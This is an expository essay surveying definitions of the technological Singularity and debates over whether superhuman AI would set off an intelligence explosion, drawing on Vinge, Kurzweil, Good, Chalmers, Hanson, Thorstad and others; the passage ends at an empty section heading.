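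One weakness of Nordhaus's method is that economic statistics could look ordinary for some time after AI had begun to replace labour, because firms take years to reorganise around a new technology. The population data showed a similar lag, with total population still appearing to fit the forecast for about twenty years after the growth rate had begun to fall. Nordhaus also published before the AI boom of the 2020s. His results are good evidence that no singularity was under way in the data he had, but weaker evidence about the rest of the century, because his date of 2100 assumes that slow trends stay slow.

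### Exponentials and S-curves

Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, thinks Kurzweil has drawn the wrong kind of curve. Modis wrote that "nothing in nature follows a pure exponential" and argued that real growth is logistic, like that of the fruit flies in the bottle. A logistic curve looks exponential at first, then flattens out below a ceiling.

Exponential and logistic growth are very hard to tell apart early on. When a logistic quantity reaches 1% of its ceiling, its percentage growth rate is still 99% of what it was at the start. At 10% of the ceiling, the rate is 90% of its starting value, a difference that noisy data could easily hide. The slowdown becomes obvious only as the quantity nears half its ceiling.

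Kurzweil describes a "knee" in the exponential curve, where growth that had seemed flat suddenly appears to explode. According to Modis, if the process is really logistic, the quantity will grow only about 100-fold after the knee. That would be fewer than seven doublings, while Kurzweil's forecast requires more than thirty between 2020 and 2045.

Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves, but argues that when one levels off, engineers have a strong incentive to find a replacement. Computers have used electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits in turn, and the overall trend continued through each change. He also calculates that the physical limits of computing are trillions of times beyond what his Singularity requires.

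The succession of technologies is real evidence, and it answers the simplest version of Modis's objection. The argument about physical limits is weaker because it shows only that growth could continue. The human population, for example, stopped accelerating with plenty of land left.

Kurzweil's book also has a chart that doesn't depend on computers and is open to a different objection. He took fifteen lists of milestones in the history of life and technology, including data Modis had gathered, and plotted how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next one. The gaps shrink steadily towards the present, which looks like accelerating progress.

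But whoever draws up such a list decides what counts as a milestone, and people know far more about recent events than about distant ones. A list might include the printing press and the personal computer, five centuries apart, but skip millions of years between two early animals. If each gap between milestones is a fixed fraction of the time remaining before the present, the milestones will cluster near the present whenever the list is made. A careful historian in 1900 could have produced a similar chart in which progress seemed to explode in 1900.

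Using fifteen lists makes it unlikely that a single author's tastes produced the pattern. But the compilers all lived at roughly the same time, and combining their lists doesn't remove the bias that comes from that.

### Which curve to watch

Alexander Chislenko, a commentator in Hanson's 1998 discussion of Vinge, doubted the practice of predicting the future from growth curves. He recalled that people had first watched the population explosion, which for a while followed a hyperbolic "law". When population growth slowed, they plotted energy consumption, and when that slowed too, they turned to the expansion into space. By 1998 they were plotting computer memory and speed.

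Chislenko thought this was natural, because the quantities that attract the most attention are those growing fastest, and these are often "just about to peak". Each time, all of history looks like preparation for that one quantity to explode, and people forget that they were recently just as excited about a different one. He compared such projections to once calculating with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years.

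His second argument was specific to computing. If programmers could model the intelligence of a small insect, a million times more memory and speed would give them only "a lot of very fast insects". Going further would require better design methods. This was a fair warning about hardware curves, but it did not rule out progress. Researchers did find better methods, and AI systems in 2026 are far more capable than insects.

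Vinge agreed that people tend to watch whatever is about to peak, but said computing was a special case because powerful computers might plausibly lead to superhuman intelligence. This gave people "some external, objective excuse" for paying particular attention to hardware. More people or more energy might make a civilisation larger, but seemed unlikely to produce a new kind of mind.

This is a good answer to Chislenko, but it gives up the growth definition. If computing matters because it may lead to superhuman minds, then the arrival of those minds is the Singularity, and the hardware curve is only evidence about when to expect it. Vinge also considered that they might never arrive, in which case, he wrote, people would find other things to be enthusiastic about. In his stories based on this possibility, technical progress runs out within a few hundred years, and people look back on the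 present as the "era of failed dreams".

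## Can one definition be met without the others?

A superhuman mind and explosive progress could each occur without the other. People who study the Singularity have distinguished its meanings since the 1990s, but many writers still combine them because they expect the events to happen together.

### Four classifications

In the 1998 discussion that Hanson organised, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named three things that "the singularity" might mean. "Verticality" was a point at which technology develops extremely fast. "Superintelligence" was the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence. "Unpredictability" was a point beyond which people today know little about the future and cannot find out more. Bostrom thought that Vinge expected all three, but he couldn't tell which of them belonged to Vinge's definition. He asked whether, if the first two came true but the future turned out to be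 fairly predictable, there would have been no singularity or Vinge would just have been wrong about what it would be like. He called this "a purely verbal question", but he wanted an answer so that people would not talk past one another.

The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg had a different list of three, which the writer Damien Broderick summarised in the same discussion. In a "Transcension", people become something more than human, for example by copying their minds into computers. At the "Inflexion Point", progress is at its fastest and starts to slow. Beyond the "Prediction Horizon", the world becomes too strange for people today to predict or understand.

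Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, later counted nine meanings. The additions included a shift to a new form of organisation, a crisis caused by growing complexity, and infinite progress in finite time, which he thought few people, if any, found plausible.

Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the writers into three schools. The Accelerating Change school, which includes Kurzweil, believes that technological change feeds on itself. The Event Horizon school, for which he names only Vinge, believes that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future far stranger than most science fiction. The Intelligence Explosion school, meaning Good and Yudkowsky himself, believes that minds smarter than any human could make themselves smarter still.

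The computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016) concluded in *The Singularity Controversy* that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. By discontinuity he meant a turning point in history beyond which people cannot predict events.

| Idea | Bostrom | Sandberg (1998) | Yudkowsky | Eden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress becomes very fast | Verticality | Inflexion Point | Accelerating Change | Acceleration |
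| Minds greater than human exist | Superintelligence | Transcension | Event Horizon | Superintelligence |
| Smarter minds build still smarter ones | not listed | not listed | Intelligence Explosion | not listed separately |
| Nobody can foresee what follows | Unpredictability | Prediction Horizon | Event Horizon | Discontinuity |

The matches are rough. Yudkowsky's Event Horizon appears twice because it combines a cause, the improvement of intelligence, with an effect, an unforeseeable future. He calls this the original meaning of "Singularity". Sandberg's longer list separates the two, but he attributes the prediction horizon to Vinge and the emergence of superintelligence to the Singularity Institute. This is hard to reconcile with Vinge's 1993 statement that superhumanity was the essence of the Singularity, though Sandberg rightly adds that Vinge's essay uses several meanings.

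Eden's formula is much harder to meet than the threshold definition because an event has to satisfy all three conditions. He discusses the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and expects superintelligence, but thinks its arrival would matter no more on a cosmic scale than the emergence of earlier complex systems. The future Chaisson expects would include a Singularity by the threshold definition but not by Eden's.

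The futurist David Wood, in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, sets four conditions: a radical break in history, AIs that are comprehensively more intelligent than humans, a change that takes perhaps a decade at most, and outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee. His definition would exclude a transformation of the world by superhuman AI that took thirty years. Adding conditions makes a definition more vivid but gives people more ways to deny that the event has happened.

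### Why the strong claims conflict

Yudkowsky argued that the core beliefs of his three schools support one another. It is easy to see why. If technology is accelerating, engineers should find ways to improve intelligence sooner. Better minds would then speed up technology further, and they would probably make the world stranger too. But each school also has a stronger claim:

- Accelerating Change: technology follows smooth curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when inventions such as AI will arrive.
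- Event Horizon: nobody can know what a superhuman mind would do without being at least as intelligent, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable.
- Intelligence Explosion: each improvement in intelligence sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, so intelligence shoots upward until it reaches physical limits.

These claims tend to contradict one another. Yudkowsky's example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, to 2099. If smarter-than-human AI arrives before then, the forecaster is claiming to know what superhuman engineers will achieve, which the strong Event Horizon claim rules out. The forecast also conflicts with the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, because engineers who think at the speed of transistors would not keep to the pace of human engineers.

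The last two claims don't fit together well either. The claim that intelligence will rise rapidly until it reaches physical limits is a prediction about a period that is supposed to be absolutely unpredictable.

Yudkowsky complained that people mash the three schools into "Singularity paste". A writer might take a date from Kurzweil, a sudden take-off from Good and an unknowable future from Vinge without noticing that the arguments undercut each other. But it is consistent to use a hardware trend to estimate when the first superhuman mind will arrive, as Vinge did, and to stop extrapolating there.

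### Four combinations of intelligence and growth

Even when ideas support one another, one can be true without the others. In the table below, explosive growth means that technology or economic output grows many times faster than it does today, whether or not the curve goes to infinity.

| | Explosive growth | No explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman intelligence | Good's intelligence explosion: meets the threshold and growth definitions | More's "Surge": meets only the threshold definition |
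| No superhuman intelligence | Kremer's population model: meets only the growth definition | Stent's golden age: meets neither |

In the 1998 discussion, Max More wrote, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity." He thought superintelligence would eventually arrive, but that it would need money and the cooperation of people and companies, and would mostly have to work at their pace. As a precedent, he pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved. He therefore predicted that progress would accelerate without a sudden break.

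More's Surge includes a Singularity under the threshold definition because superintelligent minds exist in it. More didn't call it that because he thought the term required almost vertical progress. He and Vinge could have agreed about everything that happened and still disagreed about whether it was the Singularity.

Sandberg describes a purer case, "linear takeover", in which progress does not accelerate. Human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people score between 95 and 105 on some scale, and machines start at 10 and gain 2 points a year. The machines catch up with the least intelligent people after 42.5 years and overtake the most intelligent five years later.

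Sandberg based this model on a sketch by Yudkowsky. People are bad at noticing differences between levels of intelligence far below their own, so the first four decades would look like stagnation and the next five years like an explosion. Observers could easily mistake a machine's steady progress through the human range for a sudden acceleration.

For the opposite combination, Sandberg describes a model by the economist Michael Kremer. Larger populations contain more inventors, so technology, A, grows at a percentage rate proportional to population, L:

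A′/A = BL

Here B is a constant, and A′ is the speed at which A increases. Better technology feeds more people, but they remain at subsistence level, so population grows at a fixed multiple of technology's percentage rate. This gives

L′/L = cL

where c is another constant. The growth rate rises in proportion to the population, as in von Foerster's doomsday equation, and the population goes to infinity at a finite date. Nobody in the model has to be more intelligent than people are now.

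Real populations stopped following such a curve, but economic growth sped up enormously while human brains did all the thinking. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) cites Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial society. Another jump of similar size would bring a doubling about every two weeks. Bostrom wrote that people who expect such a jump because of growth charts might find it hard to conceive of doubling times of weeks without minds much faster and more efficient than biological ones. If they are right, growth can speed up greatly without superhuman minds, but not to a doubling every few weeks.

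Bostrom had considered a less extreme case in 1998, in which people develop molecular nanotechnology, the ability to build almost anything out of individual molecules, before superintelligence. He expected very fast progress by today's standards, but he thought complex machines and medical instruments would be so hard to design that it would take several years before nanotechnology made most products. He did not count that as a singularity. It might well count under the growth definition, since very few technologies have replaced most methods of manufacturing within a few years.

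A technology can improve itself without being intelligent. In *machine learning futures 6* (2016), the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence gives the example of machine tools. Engineers used lathes and milling machines to make more precise ones, until the tools were more precise than any human hand. He calls this a "technological singularity" of precision-made tools, although physical limits prevent infinite precision. This loop increased precision without producing a greater-than-human mind or, on its own, an economic explosion.

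The molecular biologist Gunther Stent described a future with neither superhuman minds nor explosive growth. He argued in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) that progress brings itself to an end. According to reviews by Dickerson and Delbruck, he believed that hardship gives people the drive to control the world around them. Their success makes life more secure, so they pass less of this drive on to their children. Progress, which had been accelerating for millennia, would level off within a few decades. The arts and sciences would end, and people would live at leisure in a society Stent compared to Polynesia.

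The chemist Richard Dickerson disagreed, replying that farming had also freed many people from the struggle for food, and that they had used the surplus to build cities and develop writing and technology. He also noted that Stent thought chemistry and biology were finished because their subject matter was finite, while physics was finished because its subject matter was infinite. Stent's timing was wrong, because biology has had some of its most productive decades since 1969.

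Vinge noted that Stent himself had named transhuman intelligence as something that would make his forecast fail. But Stent's golden age does meet one definition of the Singularity, the Inflexion Point, because progress in his account speeds up, reaches a maximum and then slows. The same future can therefore meet one definition of the Singularity and be the standard example of a future without one under another definition.

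Unpredictability can occur on its own. Alexander Chislenko argued in the 1998 discussion that for most people this kind of Singularity had already arrived, because nobody had a good model of the technological society they lived in. Wood quotes an example from 1873, when the physicist James Clerk Maxwell used the term "singular points" for situations in which a tiny influence decides a large outcome, such as a rock balanced on a mountainside. The outcome is impossible to predict, even though neither advanced technology nor superhuman intelligence is involved.

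### How one word came to carry several meanings

Ulam's sentence of 1958 already mixed the meanings, and Vinge's essay mixed them again. The metaphor suits several of them, since a mathematical singularity can suggest endless growth and a black hole can suggest a place nobody can see into.

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, tried to keep the meaning of "Singularity" narrow. Sandberg quotes its official definition as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence", which is almost exactly the threshold definition and mentions no curve or date.

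In September 2004, a commenter named Brian Hurt suggested "technological phase change" under a blog post titled *We need a better word than "Singularity"*. Ice follows predictable rules until it melts, and then the rules for water apply, but nothing becomes infinite. Hurt's phrase keeps the idea Vinge took from physics, that the old rules stop applying, without falsely suggesting infinity.

Kurzweil's 2005 bestseller gave the word a broader meaning and a much larger audience. He defined the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so rapidly, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life. Other explanations of the word also focused on speed. An essay for the Long Now Foundation presents the metaphor as an answer to the question "What happens if our technology just keeps accelerating?" Twenty years after Kurzweil's book, *Machines of Loving Grace*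 still explained the name by treating the rate of progress as a function that shoots off toward infinity.

Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded in 2008, stretched the meaning further. It offered courses on using "exponential technologies" to solve global problems. According to Transpolitica, the university uses "singularity" to mean little more than the disruption when a new technology overtakes an old one, as digital photography did with film. In this sense, many singularities have already happened without superhuman intelligence.

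In 2013 the Singularity Institute dropped "Singularity" from its name and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the name Goertzel (2015) uses. Yudkowsky writes on his website that the term has acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations" and that the kind of Singularity he works on has little to do with Moore's law. He advises readers to "forget the word" and then discusses machines that might exceed human intelligence and improve themselves.

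Bostrom, who had tried to sort out the meanings of "singularity" in 1998, decided to replace the term too. In *Superintelligence*, he wrote that people had used it "confusedly in many disparate senses", and he chose more precise terms, mainly "intelligence explosion" and "machine superintelligence". He also wanted to separate his argument from growth curves because he thought there were stronger reasons to take machine intelligence seriously.

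Replacing "Singularity" with "intelligence explosion" leaves the arrival of the first superhuman mind without a name of its own, because the new term refers to a process. The forum LessWrong kept the old word. In its entry on the Singularity, it lists Yudkowsky's three schools and says that it broadly focuses on the intelligence explosion. People outside these circles also kept using the word, and in 2026 both Altman and Clark used it to describe the present.

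### The comparison with religion

The best-known insult to the Singularity is "the rapture of the nerds". Some Christians believe that in the Rapture, near the end of time, Jesus will take the faithful up to heaven. The science journalist John Horgan wrote in 2008 that the Singularity was "a religious rather than a scientific vision" and that scientists should work on the world's real problems. Eden cites several scholars who also regard it as a religious idea.

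People sympathetic to the Singularity noticed the resemblance too. In 1998 More wrote that the idea combined technological excitement with Christian hopes about the end of the world, and that it should be examined critically because it was so attractive. The novelist David Brin placed it in a long tradition of hoping to transcend the human condition, along with Marxism, eugenics and enthusiasm for nuclear power. Brin still considered a singularity highly likely, partly because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept", which is a reason to hope for one but not evidence that it will happen.

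Some early writing made the charge easy to support. In his contribution to the 1998 discussion, Yudkowsky, then a teenager, wrote that "my first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity". He called its final stage "the Techno-Rapture", said that it happened to every intelligent species that did not die out first, and argued that superintelligent beings would be better than humans at working out what is good. He has since disowned this position and says on his website that everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier is completely obsolete.

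Kurzweil answers the charge by saying that his predictions come from data on the exponential growth of computing. In 2007 Yudkowsky complained in response that critics had invented a fourth meaning, "Apocalyptism", in which nerds expect some huge, unspecified event, and had missed all three arguments he found interesting. Eden thinks many critics are really attacking films such as *The Terminator*. The careful writers he studied reject the idea of malevolent robots and worry instead that a superintelligence might be indifferent to people.

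Wood stresses that any serious discussion must allow for terrible outcomes as well as wonderful ones. This is only a partial answer to critics who see the Singularity as just a promise of heaven, because many religions also warn of hell.

The comparison with religion is a good reason to distrust confident promises, especially promises of immortality within the lifetime of the person making them. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that engineers can build a superhuman mind, since people can hope for something for religious reasons and still be right that it is possible. Kurzweil's reply has a similar gap, because data on computing power do not show that people will overcome death.

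Sandberg had a more practical worry, that the religious attitude cuts discussion short. He considered the Transcension the most dangerous of his three versions because it seemed so overwhelming and inevitable that people felt helpless. He wrote that they would say nobody could predict anything about the world after the Singularity and stop there, just as believers end an argument by saying "It is the Will of God".

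## Why would greater-than-human intelligence set off an explosion?

Good was certain that an intelligence explosion would follow the first ultraintelligent machine, but his argument is only a couple of sentences long and skips several steps.

### Good's argument, step by step

With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. People build a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
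2. Designing intelligent machines is one of those activities.
3. The machine can therefore design a better machine than people can, and so a better one than itself.
4. The new machine is a better designer too, so the gain can repeat.
5. Each gain makes the next one no harder to achieve.
6. Machine intelligence therefore keeps rising until human intelligence is far behind.

Good went straight from machine design to the explosion without saying that the gains have to repeat, or that they must not get harder to achieve.

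Chalmers explains why the first machine that surpasses people at design could design a machine better than itself. If people designed it, it is no better than the best machine people can design. Since it is a better designer than people, it can design something better than that, and therefore better than itself. This follows almost from the definition, but the argument covers only the first step. The first machine designs the second, so for the series to continue, the second must be a better designer than the first, not just better than people.

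The argument is also weaker when it starts from Vinge's threshold, because a mind could be more intelligent than any human overall and still be poor at designing minds. Good's machine is skilled at design by definition. Both men also compared the machine with individual people, but large teams build computers, and a machine might outthink every member of such a team and still achieve less than the team.

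### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers divided the route to an explosion into three stages:

- AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

David Chalmers argued that there will be AI before long, that AI+ (AI more intelligent than any human) will follow soon after, and that AI++ (AI far more intelligent than any human) will follow soon after that. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so he is much more cautious about timing than Vinge or Kurzweil. On the threshold definition, the Singularity happens when AI+ arrives. The explosion is the step from AI+ to AI++.

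For the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a kind of machine that people will eventually be able to simulate closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argued that if evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people should be able to do it faster. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, he gave the argument from evolution a secondary role. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had objected that intelligence might evolve extremely rarely. Anyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves must live somewhere it did, so their own existence is only weak evidence that it evolves easily.

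The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers expected them to use an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having babies reliably produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce geniuses. Making a brain simulation more accurate does not make it more intelligent either. Machine learning looks more promising because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

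The third premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Both series begin with a 10% gain, so an observer could not tell them apart after one successful round of self-improvement.

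Chalmers's argument would still work if the thesis held for only a hundred generations and one type of system. The thesis could also concern a narrower ability than general intelligence. Programming ability would be enough if better programmers could create still better programmers, and if this also improved abilities that people care about, such as doing science. Without that connection, there might be an explosion in programming and little else.

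All three premises carry the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of energy or money, a lack of interest, or a ban. Chalmers limited which obstacles count as defeaters, because counting every possible one would have made his conclusion almost trivial. He thought motives were the most likely defeaters. People might decide against building AI+, or an AI+ might conclude that a more intelligent successor would be against its own interests. When he raised the first possibility at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not prevent AI+, because it would fear that a foreign power would build it first.

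In his reply, Chalmers admitted that he had no knockdown argument that AI++ was possible. He thought his case might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on it.

Chalmers also passed on a parody of Good's argument from a teacher at one of his talks. It defines a "superteacher" as one who surpasses all existing teachers. Since teaching teachers is one of the things teachers do, a superteacher could train even better ones, and there would "unquestionably be a 'teaching explosion'". Chalmers suggested that the limits of pupils' brains might bring diminishing returns, and that designing AI might be different. He may be right, but since the parody has the same logical form as Good's argument, the case for an explosion then has to come from facts about AI design.

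### Why would machines succeed where scientists have not?

Max More had doubts about superintelligence in 1998, partly because cognitive scientists already had human-level intelligence but had not made anyone much smarter. Running an AI faster would produce Vinge's "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind at higher speed. But a fast mind would still have to wait for experiments, and a community of humans could match one such mind by dividing the work. He thought large improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

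The comparison with cognitive scientists is weaker than it seems, because AI researchers can rewrite a program, test the new version and go back to the old one if it fails, while cognitive scientists cannot do this with a living brain. The record of AI research is therefore better evidence than the record of attempts to improve human minds, and AI has improved greatly since 1998.

Engineers could also answer More's point about communities by running many copies of the same AI, though it is less clear how much the copies would add. *rebooting the singularity*, a forum post about a paper its author wrote with Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, imagines duplicating a talented AI researcher named Ava. The copies would arrive without new ideas or training, but they could learn. A company that hired ordinary engineers instead would have to take less and less talented ones as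 it grew. A commenter agreed that the first few Avas would add nearly as much as the original, but thought a company staffed only by Avas would be "a literal groupthink factory" because they would all share her blind spots. Those shared blind spots seem a good reason to expect the millionth copy to add less than the tenth, though engineers could train the copies differently.

More also conceded that once superintelligence existed, it should be easier to develop something even more intelligent. His doubts about self-improvement therefore mostly concern the step from AI to AI+, which comes before the threshold. They give more reason to expect the threshold later than to think that nothing would follow it.

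Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, raised a different problem in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He argued that people confuse the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve that intelligence. Learning to prove theorems does not teach a program to improve its own learning algorithm. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had made speech recognition much better, but people had improved deep learning without any help from speech recognition. Humans also find it much easier to get better at a particular task than to get better at learning in general.

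Walsh's distinction is a good reason to doubt that every superhuman system would start an explosion. A machine could surpass everyone at mathematics and medicine yet contribute nothing to AI research. But improving a learning algorithm is also a task, and engineers can train a system to do it. Walsh's observation that people made all the improvements was fair in 2016, but AI systems now do part of this research.

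Walsh also doubted that human intelligence was a special level beyond which improvement would take off. He asked whether a machine would have to pass the average person or the cleverest person who ever lived. Human intelligence probably isn't special in itself, but it matters somewhat here because humans have done the work of improving AI. The pace of improvement might change when machines can do that work better. The relevant comparison would then be with AI researchers, regardless of what else machines could do.

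In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, examined Walsh's arguments. He reached similar conclusions but thought a singularity was more likely than Walsh did.

### Do improvements get harder to find?

Hanson thought many people believed in a runaway because they pictured an engineer working to make itself 1% smarter. In this picture, each success speeds up all its thinking, and the next 1% is exactly as hard to gain as the last, so the improvements come faster and faster until intelligence goes to infinity.

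He rejected the assumption that the task stays equally hard. People usually make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, so extra years eventually add less, and factory workers improve more slowly the longer they have done a job. Average IQ scores rose steadily throughout the twentieth century, without accelerating.

Hanson's best example is chip design because it already contained a feedback loop. For decades engineers used computers to design better computers, which in effect made the engineers much smarter. Yet Moore's law did not speed up, because their design problems also became harder. This shows that a feedback loop does not have to accelerate. It is weaker evidence about a loop without people, since chip design always depended partly on human brains, which did not get faster.

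He also argued that a one-time gain in intelligence would produce a one-time jump in output, not faster growth. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and grows by 3%. If smarter designers cut costs so that it produces 120 units, everyone is richer from then on, but growth stays at 3%. This is true of a single gain, but Good was describing gains that cause further gains, and a series of jumps at shorter and shorter intervals would raise the growth rate. So the objection succeeds only if the jumps shrink or take longer to arrive.

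The philosopher David Thorstad made a more detailed case against such growth in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He was willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines might approach the human level, but he denied that anyone had given good reasons to expect accelerating growth to continue until machines were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

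Thorstad argues that research gets harder as the easy discoveries are made, just as fishing gets harder in a pond where nobody puts the fish back. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive, and Moore's law continued only because companies put in far more people and money. Thorstad argues that the difficulty lies in the problems, not the researchers, so AIs doing research would face it too.

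He is probably right about that, but the chip example can also support the other side. Computing power kept growing exponentially while research productivity fell sharply, because research effort grew fast enough to make up for the decline. In an intelligence explosion, the machines would supply the extra effort. Falling productivity would prevent acceleration only if the problems got harder faster than the researchers became better and more numerous.

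Thorstad's second worry is bottlenecks. If engineers make nine-tenths of a process almost instantaneous but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Mining materials, building factories and generating electricity all take time, and one slow step can delay the rest. A tenfold speed-up of AI research would still be dramatic, and machines could meanwhile look for better software to run on existing chips. But bottlenecks make an explosion within days much less plausible than one that takes years.

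He adds that physical limits will eventually slow any growth. Chalmers agrees that such limits exist but sees little reason to think the human brain is near them. If he is right, the limits would restrict how far an explosion could go but would not prevent one from starting.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a 2022 survey which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling.

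This is a strong reply to anyone who treats processor speed as a measure of intelligence, but whether growth is "linear" depends on the scale. Chess and Go players are usually rated on the Elo scale, where every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten. A rating that rises linearly therefore represents odds that grow exponentially.

Chalmers gave very little direct evidence for the proportionality thesis. He wrote that the difference in design ability between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average human was relatively small, yet it was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad makes two convincing replies. The first is that the example comes from one moment very early in the history of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. The second is that many people may have been more intelligent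 than Turing without being able to design computers, so the example shows little about intelligence as such.

Thorstad concludes that the singularity hypothesis deserves low confidence, because extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. This argument is fair against the claim that intelligence will grow by many orders of magnitude within months, but weaker against the claim that machines will surpass AI researchers and then improve faster than before for a few dozen generations. His objections show that Good was unjustified in saying an explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but not that one is impossible.

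### Yudkowsky's halving times

Hanson suggested on the Extropians' mailing list in November 1996 that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer to improve themselves. Yudkowsky (1996) answered that they would not need to get smarter at all, because greater speed would be enough.

He started from the rule that computing power doubles every two years. He then assumed that each doubling takes researchers two years of work, and that the researchers are now computers as capable as humans. After two years their speed doubles, so they do the next two years' work in one year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on. These times add up to four years, after which computing power would be infinite.

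Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and credits the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff with setting out the argument in 1985. It is logically independent of an intelligence explosion, because machines could improve in either speed or intelligence without improving in the other. But the two would reinforce each other, because faster designers could produce more intelligent successors sooner.

The argument leaves out the time needed to manufacture and install new chips. After ten doublings, the machines would have about 17 hours to achieve the next one. After twenty, they would have about a minute to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips. Faster thinking would shorten the design work, but the factories would also have to run a million times faster.

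Hanson (1996) replied the next day that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for a doubling every two "subjective" years (years as the machines experience them). In 1998 he added that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the doubling time of computer hardware. He did not think anyone would expect the doubling time to halve if the number of computer researchers doubled the next year. This is good evidence that progress does not rise in proportion to effort. It doesn't quite test Yudkowsky's case, though, because extra researchers can duplicate one another's work, while a researcher who thinks twice as fast avoids this problem.

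By then Yudkowsky no longer defended the calculation as a forecast. On 18 September 1998 he wrote that he had intended it as an illustration of positive feedback, "not a technical argument in favor of it". He agreed that it "does not describe a plausible situation", because nothing justified assuming that the doublings would continue forever or that AIs would have exactly the same abilities as human researchers.

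He still expected an explosion, and even called the illustration pessimistic because it ignored nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in intelligence itself. He explained his confidence by writing, "I, personally, think I can do it". He believed he could build a transhuman intelligence within five years if he had as much computing power as a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project. Nobody could check that claim, so it did little to replace the argument he had withdrawn.

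### The threshold without an explosion

Walsh expected superhuman machines without an intelligence explosion. In 2016 he predicted them within 30 or 40 years and suggested that people might have to do much of the programming "painfully ourselves". His forecast includes a Singularity if the term means the arrival of superhuman intelligence, although he made it in a paper arguing that the Singularity may never be near.

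Chalmers reserves the word "singularity" for the intelligence explosion, and called greater-than-human intelligence an important topic that "falls short of a full singularity". *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) distinguishes a "weak singularity", in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a "strong singularity", in which it approaches infinity in finite time. The paper recommends the strong definition because people who disagree about which level of intelligence counts can agree that infinity is above all of them. The definition is clear but useless in practice, because physical limits would almost certainly prevent a strong singularity even if machines became as much more intelligent than people as people are than mice.

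Vinge chose the word "singularity" because he expected old models of the world to fail, so whether the name fits the threshold depends on how much changes there. Suppose engineers build one slow, expensive machine that is slightly more intelligent than the cleverest person, and fifty years of further work produce nothing better. Economists could keep using their old models, and "the Singularity" would overstate the change. Now suppose the first such machine is far better than any human at science, and engineers run a million copies of it but never improve it. The old models could then fail completely, and the name would fit even though there was no explosion.

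The threshold definition covers both cases because it does not specify how much more intelligent the new minds must be or how many there must be. Requiring an explosion would rule out both.

An explosion could also begin before anything surpasses human intelligence, and so before the Singularity under the threshold definition. Chalmers points out that a system well below human level might start one if it could improve itself or design better systems. People who define the Singularity by the explosion would then say it had begun while humans were still the most intelligent minds on Earth.

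## When does self-improvement count as an explosion?

People need a rule for how fast progress must become before it counts as an explosion. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define an intelligence explosion as "a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress" that compresses years of advances into months or less. They give no exact threshold and write in a note that a precise working definition is a task for future research.

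A single jump to ten times the present pace would fit their wording, since two years of progress would then take about ten weeks. But for an explosion driven by software, they also require that AI systems be able to keep progress accelerating even if human labour and computing power stop growing.

Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) uses "intelligence explosion" for a rapid rise far beyond the human level and reserves "intelligence singularity" for the most extreme case, infinite intelligence in finite time. The mathematics of feedback helps to distinguish the two.

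### The feedback equation

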